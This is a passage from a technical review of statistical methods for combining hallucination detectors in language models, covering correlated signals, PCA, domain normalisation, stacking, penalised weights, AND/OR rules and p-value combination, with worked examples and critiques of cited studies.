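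It also requires grouping the signals correctly, and how a signal is calculated can be a poor guide. Agnimo and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 among three scores calculated in quite different ways. One uses only the answer's probability, one also checks whether alternative words would change the answer's meaning, and one compares the answer with repeated answers. Grouping by calculation method would separate the third from the other two and count much of the same evidence twice.

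Singh and colleagues tried a weighted family average, in which they weighted each head's attention to the source by how well that head separated the two classes. They report AUROC gains of 0.43 to 0.52 over the plain average. The gains are probably this large mostly because the plain average ranked answers backwards, as BEACON's cluster entropy did, and the weighting corrected the direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the signals with uncorrelated weighted sums, ordered by how much they vary. Developers usually keep the first few, but high variance does not imply a strong relation to hallucination. In the middle column of the table, the first component accounts for 97.5% of the variance within each class and has an AUROC of 0.740. The discarded component, with 2.5% of the variance, has an AUROC of 0.910.

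Something similar may have happened in a study of faked videos, *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026). Logistic regression on 25 principal components of facial movement was right 55.3% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance and was worse than with selected features. The study suggests that the evidence was spread over many subtle movements outside the high-variance components.

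PCA can still help when there are many features and few labels. Miyazato and colleagues found that compressing hidden states this way consistently improved their detectors, which had about 3,100 training answers on one dataset and 1,400 on the other. This likely helped because there were fewer weights to estimate, since removing correlation without reducing the number of dimensions made Lee and colleagues' probe worse.

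*FaithSCAN* (2026) fits a logistic regression after applying PCA separately to each of three feature families, keeping up to 64 components per family. Applying PCA separately prevents a family with large numerical values from determining most of the components, but it doesn't remove correlation between families.

### Normalising across domains

Signals can also share variation because they all respond to the subject of the question. Suppose a signal has a separation of 1.2 in both history and mathematics, but its scores are three standard deviations higher in mathematics. If half the answers in each domain are hallucinated, the AUROC is 0.802 within each domain but only 0.676 when the two are pooled. Subtracting each domain's average score brings the pooled AUROC back to 0.802.

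Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues report a severe case of this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025). They tested three signals from Llama 3.1 8B on multiplication, dates of historical events and word counts. The hidden score and matrix entropy measure how widely an answer's hidden states spread, and the attention score measures how much tokens attend to themselves. The table gives AUROCs for the smallest numerical errors they tested.

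| Signal | Maths | History | Counting | All, raw | All, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Yeats and colleagues standardize each answer's score against altered versions of the same answer rather than against domain averages. They change the number in the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 and compute the signal for all six altered answers. They then subtract the mean of those six scores from the original score and divide the result by the six scores' standard deviation. A simplified example in their slides compares 12, the correct answer to 4 × 3, with 13, 9 and 15. Only a correct answer should score lower than its altered versions.

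The normalised AUROCs on all domains together are higher than any raw AUROC within a single domain, so removing domain differences cannot explain the whole gain. The altered answers provide new evidence about whether the model finds nearby numbers more plausible. When an answer in the counting task was off by one, the smallest error, one of the altered answers was always the correct one. Yeats and colleagues also report clear separation for larger errors. But they wrote the test answers from templates and chose the best layer for each signal on the same data. Altering an answer is also harder when it is not a number.

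Ordinary normalisation by domain discards differences between domains in how often the model hallucinates, and these differences can be very large. *HalluScan* (2026) found hallucination rates ranging from 2.5% on commonsense questions to 93% on scientific ones. With equal numbers of questions from those two domains, a detector that used only the domain would have an AUROC of 0.95.

Subtracting each domain's average can make detection worse when the signal behaves the same way in every domain but hallucination rates differ. Suppose a signal has a separation of 1.2 in two equally large domains, with hallucination rates of 10% and 90%. Its average is higher in the second domain only because more answers there are hallucinated. Subtracting the averages lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.802 to 0.613. BEACON's normalisation within each dataset carries the same risk. Centring each domain on the average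 of its correct answers avoids the problem but requires labels from every domain.

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) tries to reduce domain differences without identifying the domain. For each answer, it removes the part of the hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's hidden state:

remaining part = a − (a·q / q·q) q,

where a and q are the vectors for the answer and the question. The result is at right angles to the question's vector for every answer, but its components can still correlate across answers. If some kinds of question are more likely to produce hallucinations, this projection may also remove evidence of that risk. A detector could recover it by taking an estimate of the question's risk as a separate input.

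## Stacking detectors trained on different layers and attention heads

A developer can use stacking to weight the detectors without removing the overlap between their signals. Miyazato and colleagues tried stacking with up to 1,320 detectors, one for every layer and attention head of a vision-language model. Combining detectors across heads usually helped a lot, and across layers much less. A plain average did almost as well as stacking.

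### The algorithm

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, introduced the method as an alternative to testing several models on held-out data and keeping only the winner. He used the models' held-out predictions as inputs to another model. Keeping the winner is then a special case, in which one model has all the weight. Breiman applied stacking to regression in 1996, and Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, studied it for classification. For hallucination detectors, the steps are:

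1. Set some labelled answers aside for the final test.
2. Split the rest into equal parts, called folds. Five is a common number.
3. Train each base detector on four folds and use it to score the fifth. Repeat this until every answer has a score from a version of each detector that did not train on it.
4. Fit the second model to predict the labels from these held-out scores.
5. Retrain each base detector on all five folds.
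6. Score the test answers with the retrained detectors, combine the scores with the second model and measure AUROC.

Ting and Witten got the best results when the second model combined the base models' confidence and not just their predicted labels. A majority vote discards their confidence, so a detector that puts the risk at 51% counts as much as one that puts it at 99%.

*MultiHaluDet* (2026), a hallucination detector for several languages, converts each base probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before combining them with a logistic regression. Suppose half of all answers are hallucinated and two well-calibrated detectors each estimate the risk at 80%, or 1.39 in log-odds. If the detectors' errors are independent within each class, the log-odds should be added with weights of 1, giving 2.77, or a 94% risk. If one detector is a copy of the other, the risk should stay at 80%, which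 weights of a half each achieve. The regression learns its weights from labeled answers, so it can handle either case.

*Application of Artificial Intelligence for Fraudulent Banking Operations Recognition* (2026) points out a weakness in step 5. The second model learns from the scores of several fold-trained detectors, but in use it receives scores from one detector retrained on more data. Those scores may therefore be more accurate and distributed differently. Using more folds reduces this difference but takes more computation.

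### Fitting the second model on training scores

A developer could save time by skipping the folds and fitting the second model to the base detectors' scores on their own training answers, but this gives more weight to models that overfit, according to *pystacked* (2022), which describes stacking software for the statistics program Stata. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) warns that the combined model will do poorly on new data.

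The formulas from the constructed example show how bad this can get. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled answers, half of them hallucinated, and two detectors with independent errors within each class. One is a single signal with a separation of 1. The other is a probe with 500 uncorrelated inputs, which would have a separation of 0.5 if its weights were perfect. With fitted weights, its separation on new answers is about

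0.5²/√(0.5² + 4 × 500/1,000) = 0.17.

The separation on the training answers is √(0.5² + 2) = 1.5, because the fitted weights also pick up chance differences between the two classes in that sample.

| Detector | AUROC, training answers | AUROC, new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single signal | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Probe | 0.856 | 0.547 |
| Both, weights fitted to training scores | 0.899 | 0.688 |
| Both, weights fitted to held-out scores | – | 0.763 |

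With training scores, the second model gives the nearly useless probe 1.5 times the weight of the signal, and the combination does much worse than the signal alone. With held-out scores, the probe gets about a sixth of the signal's weight, and the combination does slightly better than the signal alone. Using training scores probably also hurt Phillips and colleagues' combination of semantic entropy and a probe.

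### EnsemHalDet

Miyazato and colleagues tested three open vision-language models on two sets of questions about images, CRAG-MM (3,874 questions) and MMMU-Pro (1,730). GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and about 80% were wrong. The researchers used 80% of the answers for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

Each detector was a logistic regression fitted to the vectors from one attention head or one layer's hidden state, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Llama-3.2-11B and Pixtral-12B each have 40 layers with 32 heads per layer, which gives 1,280 head detectors and 40 layer detectors per model, or 1,320 in all. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads per layer, which gives 784 head detectors and 28 layer detectors, or 812 in all.

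The researchers ranked the detectors on half of the validation answers and kept the best 30 heads and 10 layers. They then used forward selection on the other half to choose up to ten detectors, and combined those with a second logistic regression. They don't say which answers they used to fit this regression. Because every base detector has the same number of inputs, the detectors probably overfit to a similar degree, so even using their scores on the answers they were trained on might not have distorted the weights much.

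The table gives AUROCs averaged over five runs. "Joined" means one detector trained on all the selected layers' vectors together.

| Dataset and model | Best head | Heads, stacked | Best layer | Layers, joined | Layers, averaged | Layers, stacked | Heads and layers, stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
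| CRAG-MM, Pixtral | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama | 0.812 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

Stacking heads raised AUROC by 0.029 to 0.065 in five of the six settings. Joining the heads' vectors was much less effective and did worse than the best single head in three settings. Stacking layers raised AUROC by at most 0.003 on CRAG-MM and by 0.015 to 0.025 on MMMU-Pro. The table has exceptions to Miyazato and colleagues' claim that combining detectors beats both the best single detector and joined features in all settings. One exception is the heads for Qwen on MMMU-Pro.

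Compressing the hidden states with PCA mattered more than combining them. For Llama on CRAG-MM, compression raised the best layer's AUROC from 0.755 to 0.857.

Adding detectors trained on attention heads to those trained on layers lowered AUROC in four of the six settings, by 0.006 to 0.024. The only clear gain was 0.010, for Qwen on CRAG-MM. Forward selection could have chosen the same layers as before and ignored the heads, so the losses probably came from chance in the selection. On MMMU-Pro, it used only about 86 answers, few enough that an inferior head can easily look useful.

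For Pixtral on MMMU-Pro, the results and standard deviations for heads and layers together are identical to those for heads alone under all four combination methods. Either the search chose only heads in every run, although layers alone would have reached 0.826, or the table repeats one set of numbers by mistake.

Using both types of detector also takes longer. Generating an answer took 2.5 seconds without detectors, 3.1 with the head detectors, 4.6 with the layer detectors and 5.2 with both. Miyazato and colleagues suggest that using only one type may be more practical.

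### Why stacking does not cure correlation

Held-out scores prevent the second model from rewarding overfitting, but the base detectors can still make the same mistakes. Suppose K detectors each have a separation of d and every pair has a within-class correlation of r. The best weights are then equal, and the separation of the average is

d√(K/(1 + (K − 1)r)).

If each detector has separation d and any two have correlation r, the separation of their average can never exceed d/√r, however many detectors are averaged. With d = 1.2, each detector has an AUROC of 0.802. Averaging ten of them raises this to 0.856 if r = 0.6, but only to 0.805 if r = 0.97. As more detectors are added, the AUROC approaches 0.863 for r = 0.6 and 0.806 for r = 0.97.

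The formula also gives a rough estimate of the correlations between detectors in EnsemHalDet. For Llama on CRAG-MM, stacking raised AUROC from 0.787 to 0.843 for heads and from 0.857 to 0.860 for layers. If the search chose ten equally accurate detectors each time, the within-class correlation would be about 0.6 among heads and 0.97 among layers. The real correlations are probably lower, because the other detectors are likely to be weaker than the best one.

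A difference in this direction makes sense. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, whereas each head computes its own output.

### Sixty-five detectors in a competition

EnsemHalDet grew out of a competition entry by Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025), described in *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*. The entry finished fifth in a Meta contest on CRAG-MM questions. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" scored zero.

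The team used Llama-3.2-11B and kept the detectors that were best at recognising correct answers, 7 for layers and 58 for heads. They averaged the detectors' outputs and replaced an answer with "I don't know" unless the average probability that it was correct exceeded 0.65. These are the results for single questions:

| Detectors averaged | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
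| None | 20.7% | 73.5% | 5.8% | −0.528 |
| 7 layers | 9.9% | 8.9% | 81.2% | 0.010 |
| 58 heads | 8.1% | 4.6% | 87.3% | 0.035 |
| All 65 | 8.2% | 4.5% | 87.3% | 0.036 |

The detectors removed 94% of the wrong answers, but also 61% of the correct ones. A system that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 0, so the final score of 0.036 is a small gain over not answering. The entry scored similarly on the organisers' private test questions, with 0.036 and 0.034 on the two single-question tasks.

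Adding the layer detectors to the head detectors made almost no difference, and in longer conversations it lowered the score from 0.097 to 0.094. This is weak evidence that the layer detectors are redundant, because a plain average of all 65 detectors gives the head detectors 89% of the weight. Averaging each group separately and then combining the two averages would have been a fairer test.

The heads also scored higher than the layers here, whereas in EnsemHalDet the stacked layers had the higher AUROC for the same model and dataset. The 0.65 threshold could explain this difference. An average of many weakly correlated probabilities varies less than an average of a few strongly correlated ones, so fewer answers exceed the threshold. When three-quarters of the answers are wrong, withholding more of them raises the score even if the detector ranks them no better.

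### Ridge, lasso and non-negative weights

A developer can make the second model's weights more stable by penalizing large ones. A ridge penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. If two detectors are near-copies, splitting a weight of 1 equally between them reduces that sum from 1 to 0.5, so ridge spreads the weight over both. A lasso penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way, so small chance differences can determine which detector gets the weight.

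Suppose two detectors both have a true separation of 1.2 and their within-class correlation is 0.97. With 100 labels, their measured separations could easily be 1.22 and 1.18 by chance.

| Second model | Weight on detector 1 | Weight on detector 2 | AUROC on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.28 | −0.06 | 0.802 |
| Ridge | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.804 |
| Lasso | 1.02 | 0 | 0.802 |
| Non-negative weights | 1.22 | 0 | 0.802 |

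If the sample had happened to favour detector 2, lasso would have dropped detector 1 instead. The choice hardly affects AUROC as long as both detectors keep working. But if detector 1 later produced only noise, AUROC would fall to 0.5 for the lasso combination and 0.665 for the ridge combination. If detector 2 failed instead, lasso would stay at 0.802 and ridge would fall to 0.769. Ridge is therefore safer when a developer can't tell which detector might fail, while lasso requires running only one.

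Breiman described similar instability in regressions that keep only a subset of the variables. A slight change in the data can alter the fitted equation drastically, whereas ridge estimates change little when one case is deleted. He proposed multiplying each ordinary regression weight by a non-negative factor and limiting the sum of the factors. This method, the non-negative garrote, can drop a variable but never reverses the sign of its weight, so a suppressor can keep its negative weight.

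Requiring the weights themselves to be non-negative is stricter. It rules out fragile cancellations between nearly identical signals, but also useful suppressors like signal 2 in the constructed example. According to Ting and Witten, this restriction was crucial to guaranteeing that Breiman's stacked regressions were more accurate than the single best predictor. *Systematic Ensemble Learning for Regression* (2014) adds that Breiman got more accurate results from stacking ridge and subset selection regressions together than from either kind alone.

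Non-negative weights have since become a standard choice. *pystacked* describes non-negative weights that add up to 1 as typical, and Bouchard and Chauhan's weighted average follows the same rule. *What is to be gained by ensemble models* (2024), a study of spectroscopic data, lists non-negative weights and lasso as the standard options. *MultiHaluDet* instead uses a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights but allows negative ones.

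### When equal weights are enough

In EnsemHalDet, fitting the weights made little difference. Across the 18 comparisons of stacking with a plain average, the median gain was 0.001 and no difference exceeded 0.005. The researchers had already selected the most accurate detectors, which were probably similar enough that equal weights were close to optimal.

Fitting the weights also introduces estimation error, which lowers AUROC. If Miyazato and colleagues fitted the second model on the CRAG-MM validation answers, they had about 390 answers for each model, of which about 80 were correct for Llama. By the approximation from the constructed example, estimating ten weights from that sample without a penalty would lower an AUROC of 0.856 by about 0.008. Fitting would help only if the better weights raised AUROC by more than that.

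Fitted weights are more useful when the models differ in quality. Smyth and Wolpert (1997) stacked two kinds of model for estimating probability distributions. Stacking beat equal weights, the single model that did best in cross-validation, and even the single model that did best on the test data.

### Five layers against the best one

Wolpert recommended stacking for almost any real problem but acknowledged that a single model sometimes does better. The mean-shift study by Lee and colleagues suggests that one layer can be nearly enough to detect hallucinations. Their method, LayerMix, fits a ridge-penalised logistic regression to each layer's hidden states, picks the five best layers by cross-validation and averages their predictions with equal weights. The table gives average AUROCs over three models and three datasets.

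| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five best layers, averaged (LayerMix) | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen in hindsight | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Learned attention across layers (CLAP) | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Hidden states of three layers, joined | 0.870 |

LayerMix averages five layers and scores 0.002 higher than the best single layer. The gain was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but averaging three or ten layers gave 0.952, no better than one layer. In a wider test with 25 models, the gain never exceeded 0.008. Choosing five layers for their diversity gave 0.944, so dissimilar layers are not worth including if they are much less accurate.

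The strength of the penalty mattered far more. On instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty raised the AUROC of the best single layer from 0.935 to 0.957, and LayerMix then reached 0.960.

A well-penalised logistic regression on one layer also beat more complex designs. Lee and colleagues built 12 alternatives, including detectors that track how hidden states change between layers. The 11 they could test within a single dataset scored between 0.680 and 0.890. Replacing the logistic regression with a neural network changed AUROC by at most 0.002. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* also found little benefit from neural networks, with differences of at most 0.01 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

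Some alternatives may have scored low because of how the researchers fitted them. The detector that joined an early, a middle and a late layer scored 0.870, while the middle layer alone scored 0.941. A well-penalised fit should not lose that much from two extra layers. Using several layers did help in *PARALLAX* (2026), where four layers from the upper part of the network together scored 0.017 higher than the best of the four alone.

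The data also limit what the study can show. Lee and colleagues used ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated answers, which a single layer already separates so well that a combination has little room to improve. The direction they fitted on such pairs did no better than chance on a model's own answers. Transfer was weak even between ready-made datasets. A probe for Mistral-7B averaged an AUROC of 0.703 after adapting to 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, compared with 0.931 for a probe trained on that dataset.

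EnsemHalDet provides a partial check because it used answers the models generated themselves. On CRAG-MM, stacking layers changed AUROC by between −0.001 and 0.003, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. The larger gains on MMMU-Pro may come partly from avoiding a bad choice of layer, since the researchers had only about 86 validation answers to rank the layers. For Qwen, the standard deviation of AUROC across the five runs fell from 0.062 with the best single layer to 0.021 with stacking.

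## Combining verdicts and p-values from several detectors

Stacking combines scores before applying a threshold. A developer can instead give each score its own threshold and combine the verdicts. An AND rule flags an answer only when both scores exceed their thresholds, and an OR rule flags it when either does. Huang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) tested both rules on Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*.

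### AND and OR rules

The conflict and ignorance scores come from the vector that the model's last layer turns into token scores. The method treats each number in the vector as evidence for or against each possible token. Conflict is high when evidence is strong both for and against the same token, and ignorance is high when there is little evidence against any token. The test used questions about images that tend to cause hallucinations.

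| Flag an answer when | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict is high | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.907 |
| Ignorance is high | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
| Both are high (AND) | 0.929 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Either is high (OR) | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.923 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the rule flags. With fixed thresholds, an AND rule cannot have higher recall than either score alone. Developers accept this loss in the hope of higher precision, but here the AND rule's precision only matched that of the conflict score alone. The OR rule had the highest recall, and its precision was between those of the two scores.

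The AND rule gained no precision because the two scores raised most of their false alarms on the same answers. The published figures imply that conflict flagged about 31% of the correct answers, ignorance flagged 35%, and 30% were flagged by both. If the scores' errors had been independent among correct answers and among incorrect ones, both would have flagged only about 11% of the correct answers, and the AND rule's precision would have been about 0.97. These figures suggest that the scores mostly overlap, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they are complementary.

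The OR rule's higher F1 is weak evidence of an improvement. The figures imply that about 82% of the answers were hallucinated, which is surprisingly high, since the much smaller 7B version of the model answered 73% of the paper's hallucination questions correctly. When hallucinations are this common, F1 favours rules that flag more answers. A rule that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.90, slightly above the AND rule's 0.896. Youden's index, which is recall minus the share of correct answers flagged, does not depend on how common hallucinations are, and is about 0.58 for conflict alone and 0.57 for the OR rule.

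The comparison is also incomplete because Huang and colleagues chose each score's threshold separately, using Youden's index, and reused those thresholds in the AND and OR rules. An OR rule needs higher thresholds than a single score to produce the same number of false alarms, and an AND rule needs lower ones. Two invented signals, each with a separation of 1.2 and with errors that are independent within each class, illustrate how much this matters.

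| Rule | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinated answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 27% | 73% |
| AND, same thresholds | 8% | 53% |
| OR, same thresholds | 47% | 92% |
| AND, lower thresholds | 27% | 80% |
| OR, higher thresholds | 27% | 81% |
| Sum of the two signals | 27% | 86% |

With half the answers hallucinated and the original thresholds, F1 is 0.66 for AND, 0.73 for one signal and 0.77 for OR. The order is the same as in the experiment, but AND and OR perform almost equally well when the thresholds are adjusted. Both do worse than the sum because, like a majority vote, they discard each detector's confidence.

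### Turning scores into p-values

P-values put different signals on a common scale, which makes it easier to set a limit on false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model is likely to answer the prompt without hallucinating, and the detector flags the prompt if the evidence against this is strong enough.

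They measure that evidence with conformal p-values, which compare a new score with scores from a calibration set of prompts the model answered correctly:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one)/(1 + number of calibration scores).

Suppose a calibration set has ten correct answers with risk scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and a new answer scores 0.55. Two calibration answers score at least as high, so p = 3/11, or 0.27. A new answer that scores 0.90 is above all ten, so its p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. This is the lowest p-value possible with this set, so a developer who flags answers at p ≤ 0.05 would need at least 19 calibration answers.

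*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works with any score. If a new correct answer comes from the same distribution as the calibration answers, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its p-value is therefore 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. A p-value with this property is called valid. The p-value is not the probability that the answer is correct, because that probability also depends on how common hallucinations are and what scores they receive.

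### Fisher's method and double-counting

Fisher's method, the classic way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms:

T = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K).

If the K p-values are independent and the null hypothesis is true, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. For two p-values with product q, the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q). Two p-values of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025, so their combined p-value is 0.0025 × 6.99 ≈ 0.017. Two independent signals would justify this lower value, but if the second signal is a copy of the first, the p-value should still be 0.05. Combining five copies of the same p-value of 0.05 gives 0.0009. Treating copies as independent is the same error as multiplying by one warning's likelihood ratio several times.

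The error also raises the false alarm rate above its limit. With five copies of the same p-value and a limit of 5%, Fisher's method flags an answer whenever that p-value is below 0.16, so it flags 16% of correct answers.

### Rules that tolerate dependence

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) studies rules that remain valid however the p-values depend on each other. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values. Another rule doubles the average, and no factor smaller than 2 guarantees validity in general. A third multiplies the geometric mean by e, about 2.718.

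The Simes rule sorts the K p-values, multiplies the smallest by K, the second smallest by K/2, the third by K/3 and so on, and takes the lowest result. Simes assumed independence, and later work extended the rule to a large class of dependent p-values. Hommel made it valid under any dependence by multiplying that result by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction uses the same sum for testing many hypotheses at once.

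*Cauchy combination test* (Liu and Xie, 2018) introduced the Cauchy combination for genetic data. The method converts each p-value p to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results, and converts the average t back to a p-value, 0.5 − arctan(t)/π. The combined p-value is exactly valid if the original p-values are independent or identical.

The table applies each rule to three sets of p-values. The last set has one strong signal and four uninformative ones.

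| Rule | Two copies of 0.05 | Five copies of 0.05 | One 0.004, four 0.5 | Valid under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.017 | 0.0009 | 0.084 | Independence |
| Bonferroni | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.020 | Any dependence |
| Twice the average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Any dependence |
| e × geometric mean | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.52 | Any dependence |
| Hommel (Benjamini–Yekutieli sum) | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.046 | Any dependence |
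| Simes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.020 | Independence and many other cases |
| Cauchy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.020 | Independence or exact copies; otherwise often approximate |

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that, within two broad classes of rules, only the Simes and Cauchy rules need the same threshold for independent p-values as for identical ones. This property makes them attractive when a developer doesn't know how much the signals overlap, but the shared threshold does not guarantee validity when the dependence falls between these two extremes.

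Liu and Xie prove that the Cauchy method's approximation becomes accurate as the p-value approaches zero, provided that each pair of underlying test statistics is jointly normal. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to six other common families of dependence. The result is more reassuring for a false-alarm limit of 0.1% than for one of 10%. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) points to simulations in which the Cauchy method seems to raise too many false alarms.

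The Cauchy combination also fails when a conformal p-value equals exactly 1, which can happen. The tangent is then minus infinity, and the combined p-value is 1 whatever the other p-values are. A semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, always gives a p-value of 1, so this rule could never flag a wrong answer that the model repeated every time. Capping p-values slightly below 1 avoids the infinity, but a p-value of 0.996 still exactly cancels one of 0.004.

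### What the stricter rules give up

Combination methods that limit false alarms under any dependence between signals detect fewer hallucinations. With false alarms limited to 5%, a signal with a separation of 1.2 detects 33% of hallucinations on its own. The next table shows what happens when a detector combines five exact copies of that signal.

| Rule | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinated answers flagged |
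|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 16% | 58% |
| Simes or Cauchy | 5% | 33% |
| Twice the average | 2.5% | 22% |
| Hommel | 2.2% | 21% |
| e × geometric mean | 1.8% | 19% |
| Bonferroni | 1% | 13% |

Fisher's method catches the most hallucinations only because it exceeds the false-alarm limit. Bonferroni loses the most detections because it corrects for each copy of a signal as if it were another chance for a false alarm. With five independent signals of this strength, Bonferroni would catch 50% of hallucinations, while summing the signals would catch 85% at the same false-alarm limit.

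In simulations, Vovk and Wang found that Bonferroni worked best among their rules when tests were almost independent, and that the arithmetic and geometric means did better when tests were very similar. Using twice the average p-value is a poor choice if one detector may catch an error that the others miss. With five signals and a limit of 5%, a single p-value above 0.125 prevents a flag.

### How Li and colleagues combine their scores

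Li and colleagues tested seven scores, including semantic entropy, variants of it, and the similarity of wording between replies. They computed every score from the same 20 replies to a prompt, so the scores are likely to overlap heavily and Fisher's method would be unsafe. They chose the Benjamini–Yekutieli sum instead. Their detector sorts the K p-values and flags the prompt if, for any position j in the list, the jth smallest is at most

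α × j/(K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)),

where α is the limit on false alarms and ε is a safety margin for a small calibration set. Without the margin, this is Hommel's rule. For seven scores and a limit of 10%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0055, or the second smallest at most 0.011, and so on up to 0.039 for the largest.

The margin allows a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal p-values give. Suppose a developer has 19 calibration answers and flags any answer that scores above all of them. The false alarm rate averages 5% over possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 10% for 14% of them. Li and colleagues instead guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the developer's own calibration set will keep the rate within the limit.

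The guarantee requires a large calibration set. For seven scores, a false alarm limit of 10%, a probability of 90% and ε = 0.5, the paper's condition requires roughly 12,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the number used in most of the experiments, no value of ε satisfies the condition. Li and colleagues say their results suggest that very large sets are unnecessary in practice, but those results are AUROCs and the share of hallucinations caught at a false alarm rate of 10%. Li and colleagues don't report the rule's actual false alarm rate with the limit set to 10%, which is what the guarantee concerns.

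They also state that the guarantee holds even if the calibration set lacks diversity. That seems too strong, because conformal p-values are valid only if new correctly answered prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. If a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about mathematics, correct answers could score higher than they did in calibration, so the detector could flag far more than 10% of them.

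The guarantee also does not limit the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts lead to hallucinations, and the detector flags 75% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 375 correct flags and 950 false ones, so 72% of its flags are false.

### Results against the best single score

Li and colleagues mostly labelled replies by their word overlap with a reference answer. On CoQA and TriviaQA, they counted a prompt as free of hallucination if at least 18 of its 20 replies passed. They required only 16 on HaluEval and 14 on GSM8K. They repeated some tests with labels from a judge model. The table compares the combination's AUROC with that of the single score that did best on the test data in each setting.

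| Dataset and labels | Settings | Combination minus best single score |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, word overlap | 4 | −0.002 to +0.012 |
| CoQA, word overlap | 4 | +0.007 to +0.010 |
| TriviaQA, word overlap | 4 | +0.002 to +0.004 |
| CoQA, judge model | 4 | −0.021 to −0.016 |
| TriviaQA, judge model | 4 | −0.003 to 0.000 |
| CoQA, word overlap, Qwen3-4B | 1 | −0.058 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), final number | 2 | −0.133 and −0.097 |

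The combination won in 10 of the first 12 settings but in none of the other 11. On HaluEval with judge labels, it also came second to a single score. The choice of labels probably matters because one of the seven scores, lexical similarity, measures word overlap between replies, and labels based on word overlap suit it unusually well. With Llama-2-13B on CoQA, the AUROC of lexical similarity fell from 0.884 to 0.735 when the judge model supplied the labels.

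The combination can help when a developer does not know in advance which score will work. Averaged over all settings, its AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for both a plain average and a majority vote. No single score did well everywhere. The score that ranked first in every CoQA setting with judge labels had an AUROC below 0.5 on mathematics.

The rule also works fairly well when some signals rank answers backwards. For Qwen3-4B, two of the seven scores had AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.37. A plain average of the scores had an AUROC of 0.471, while the rule reached 0.761. A backwards signal gives hallucinated prompts high p-values, which can pull an average the wrong way. Li and colleagues' rule needs only a few low p-values, so it can still flag the prompt using the other signals. But it cannot make use of the backwards signal, whereas a logistic combination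 could by giving it a negative weight.

### Controlling false alarms and ranking answers

Limiting false alarms and achieving a high AUROC are different goals. In the example with five copies, every rule has the same AUROC, 0.802, because each one ranks answers in the same order as the original signal. The rules differ only in where they place the threshold.

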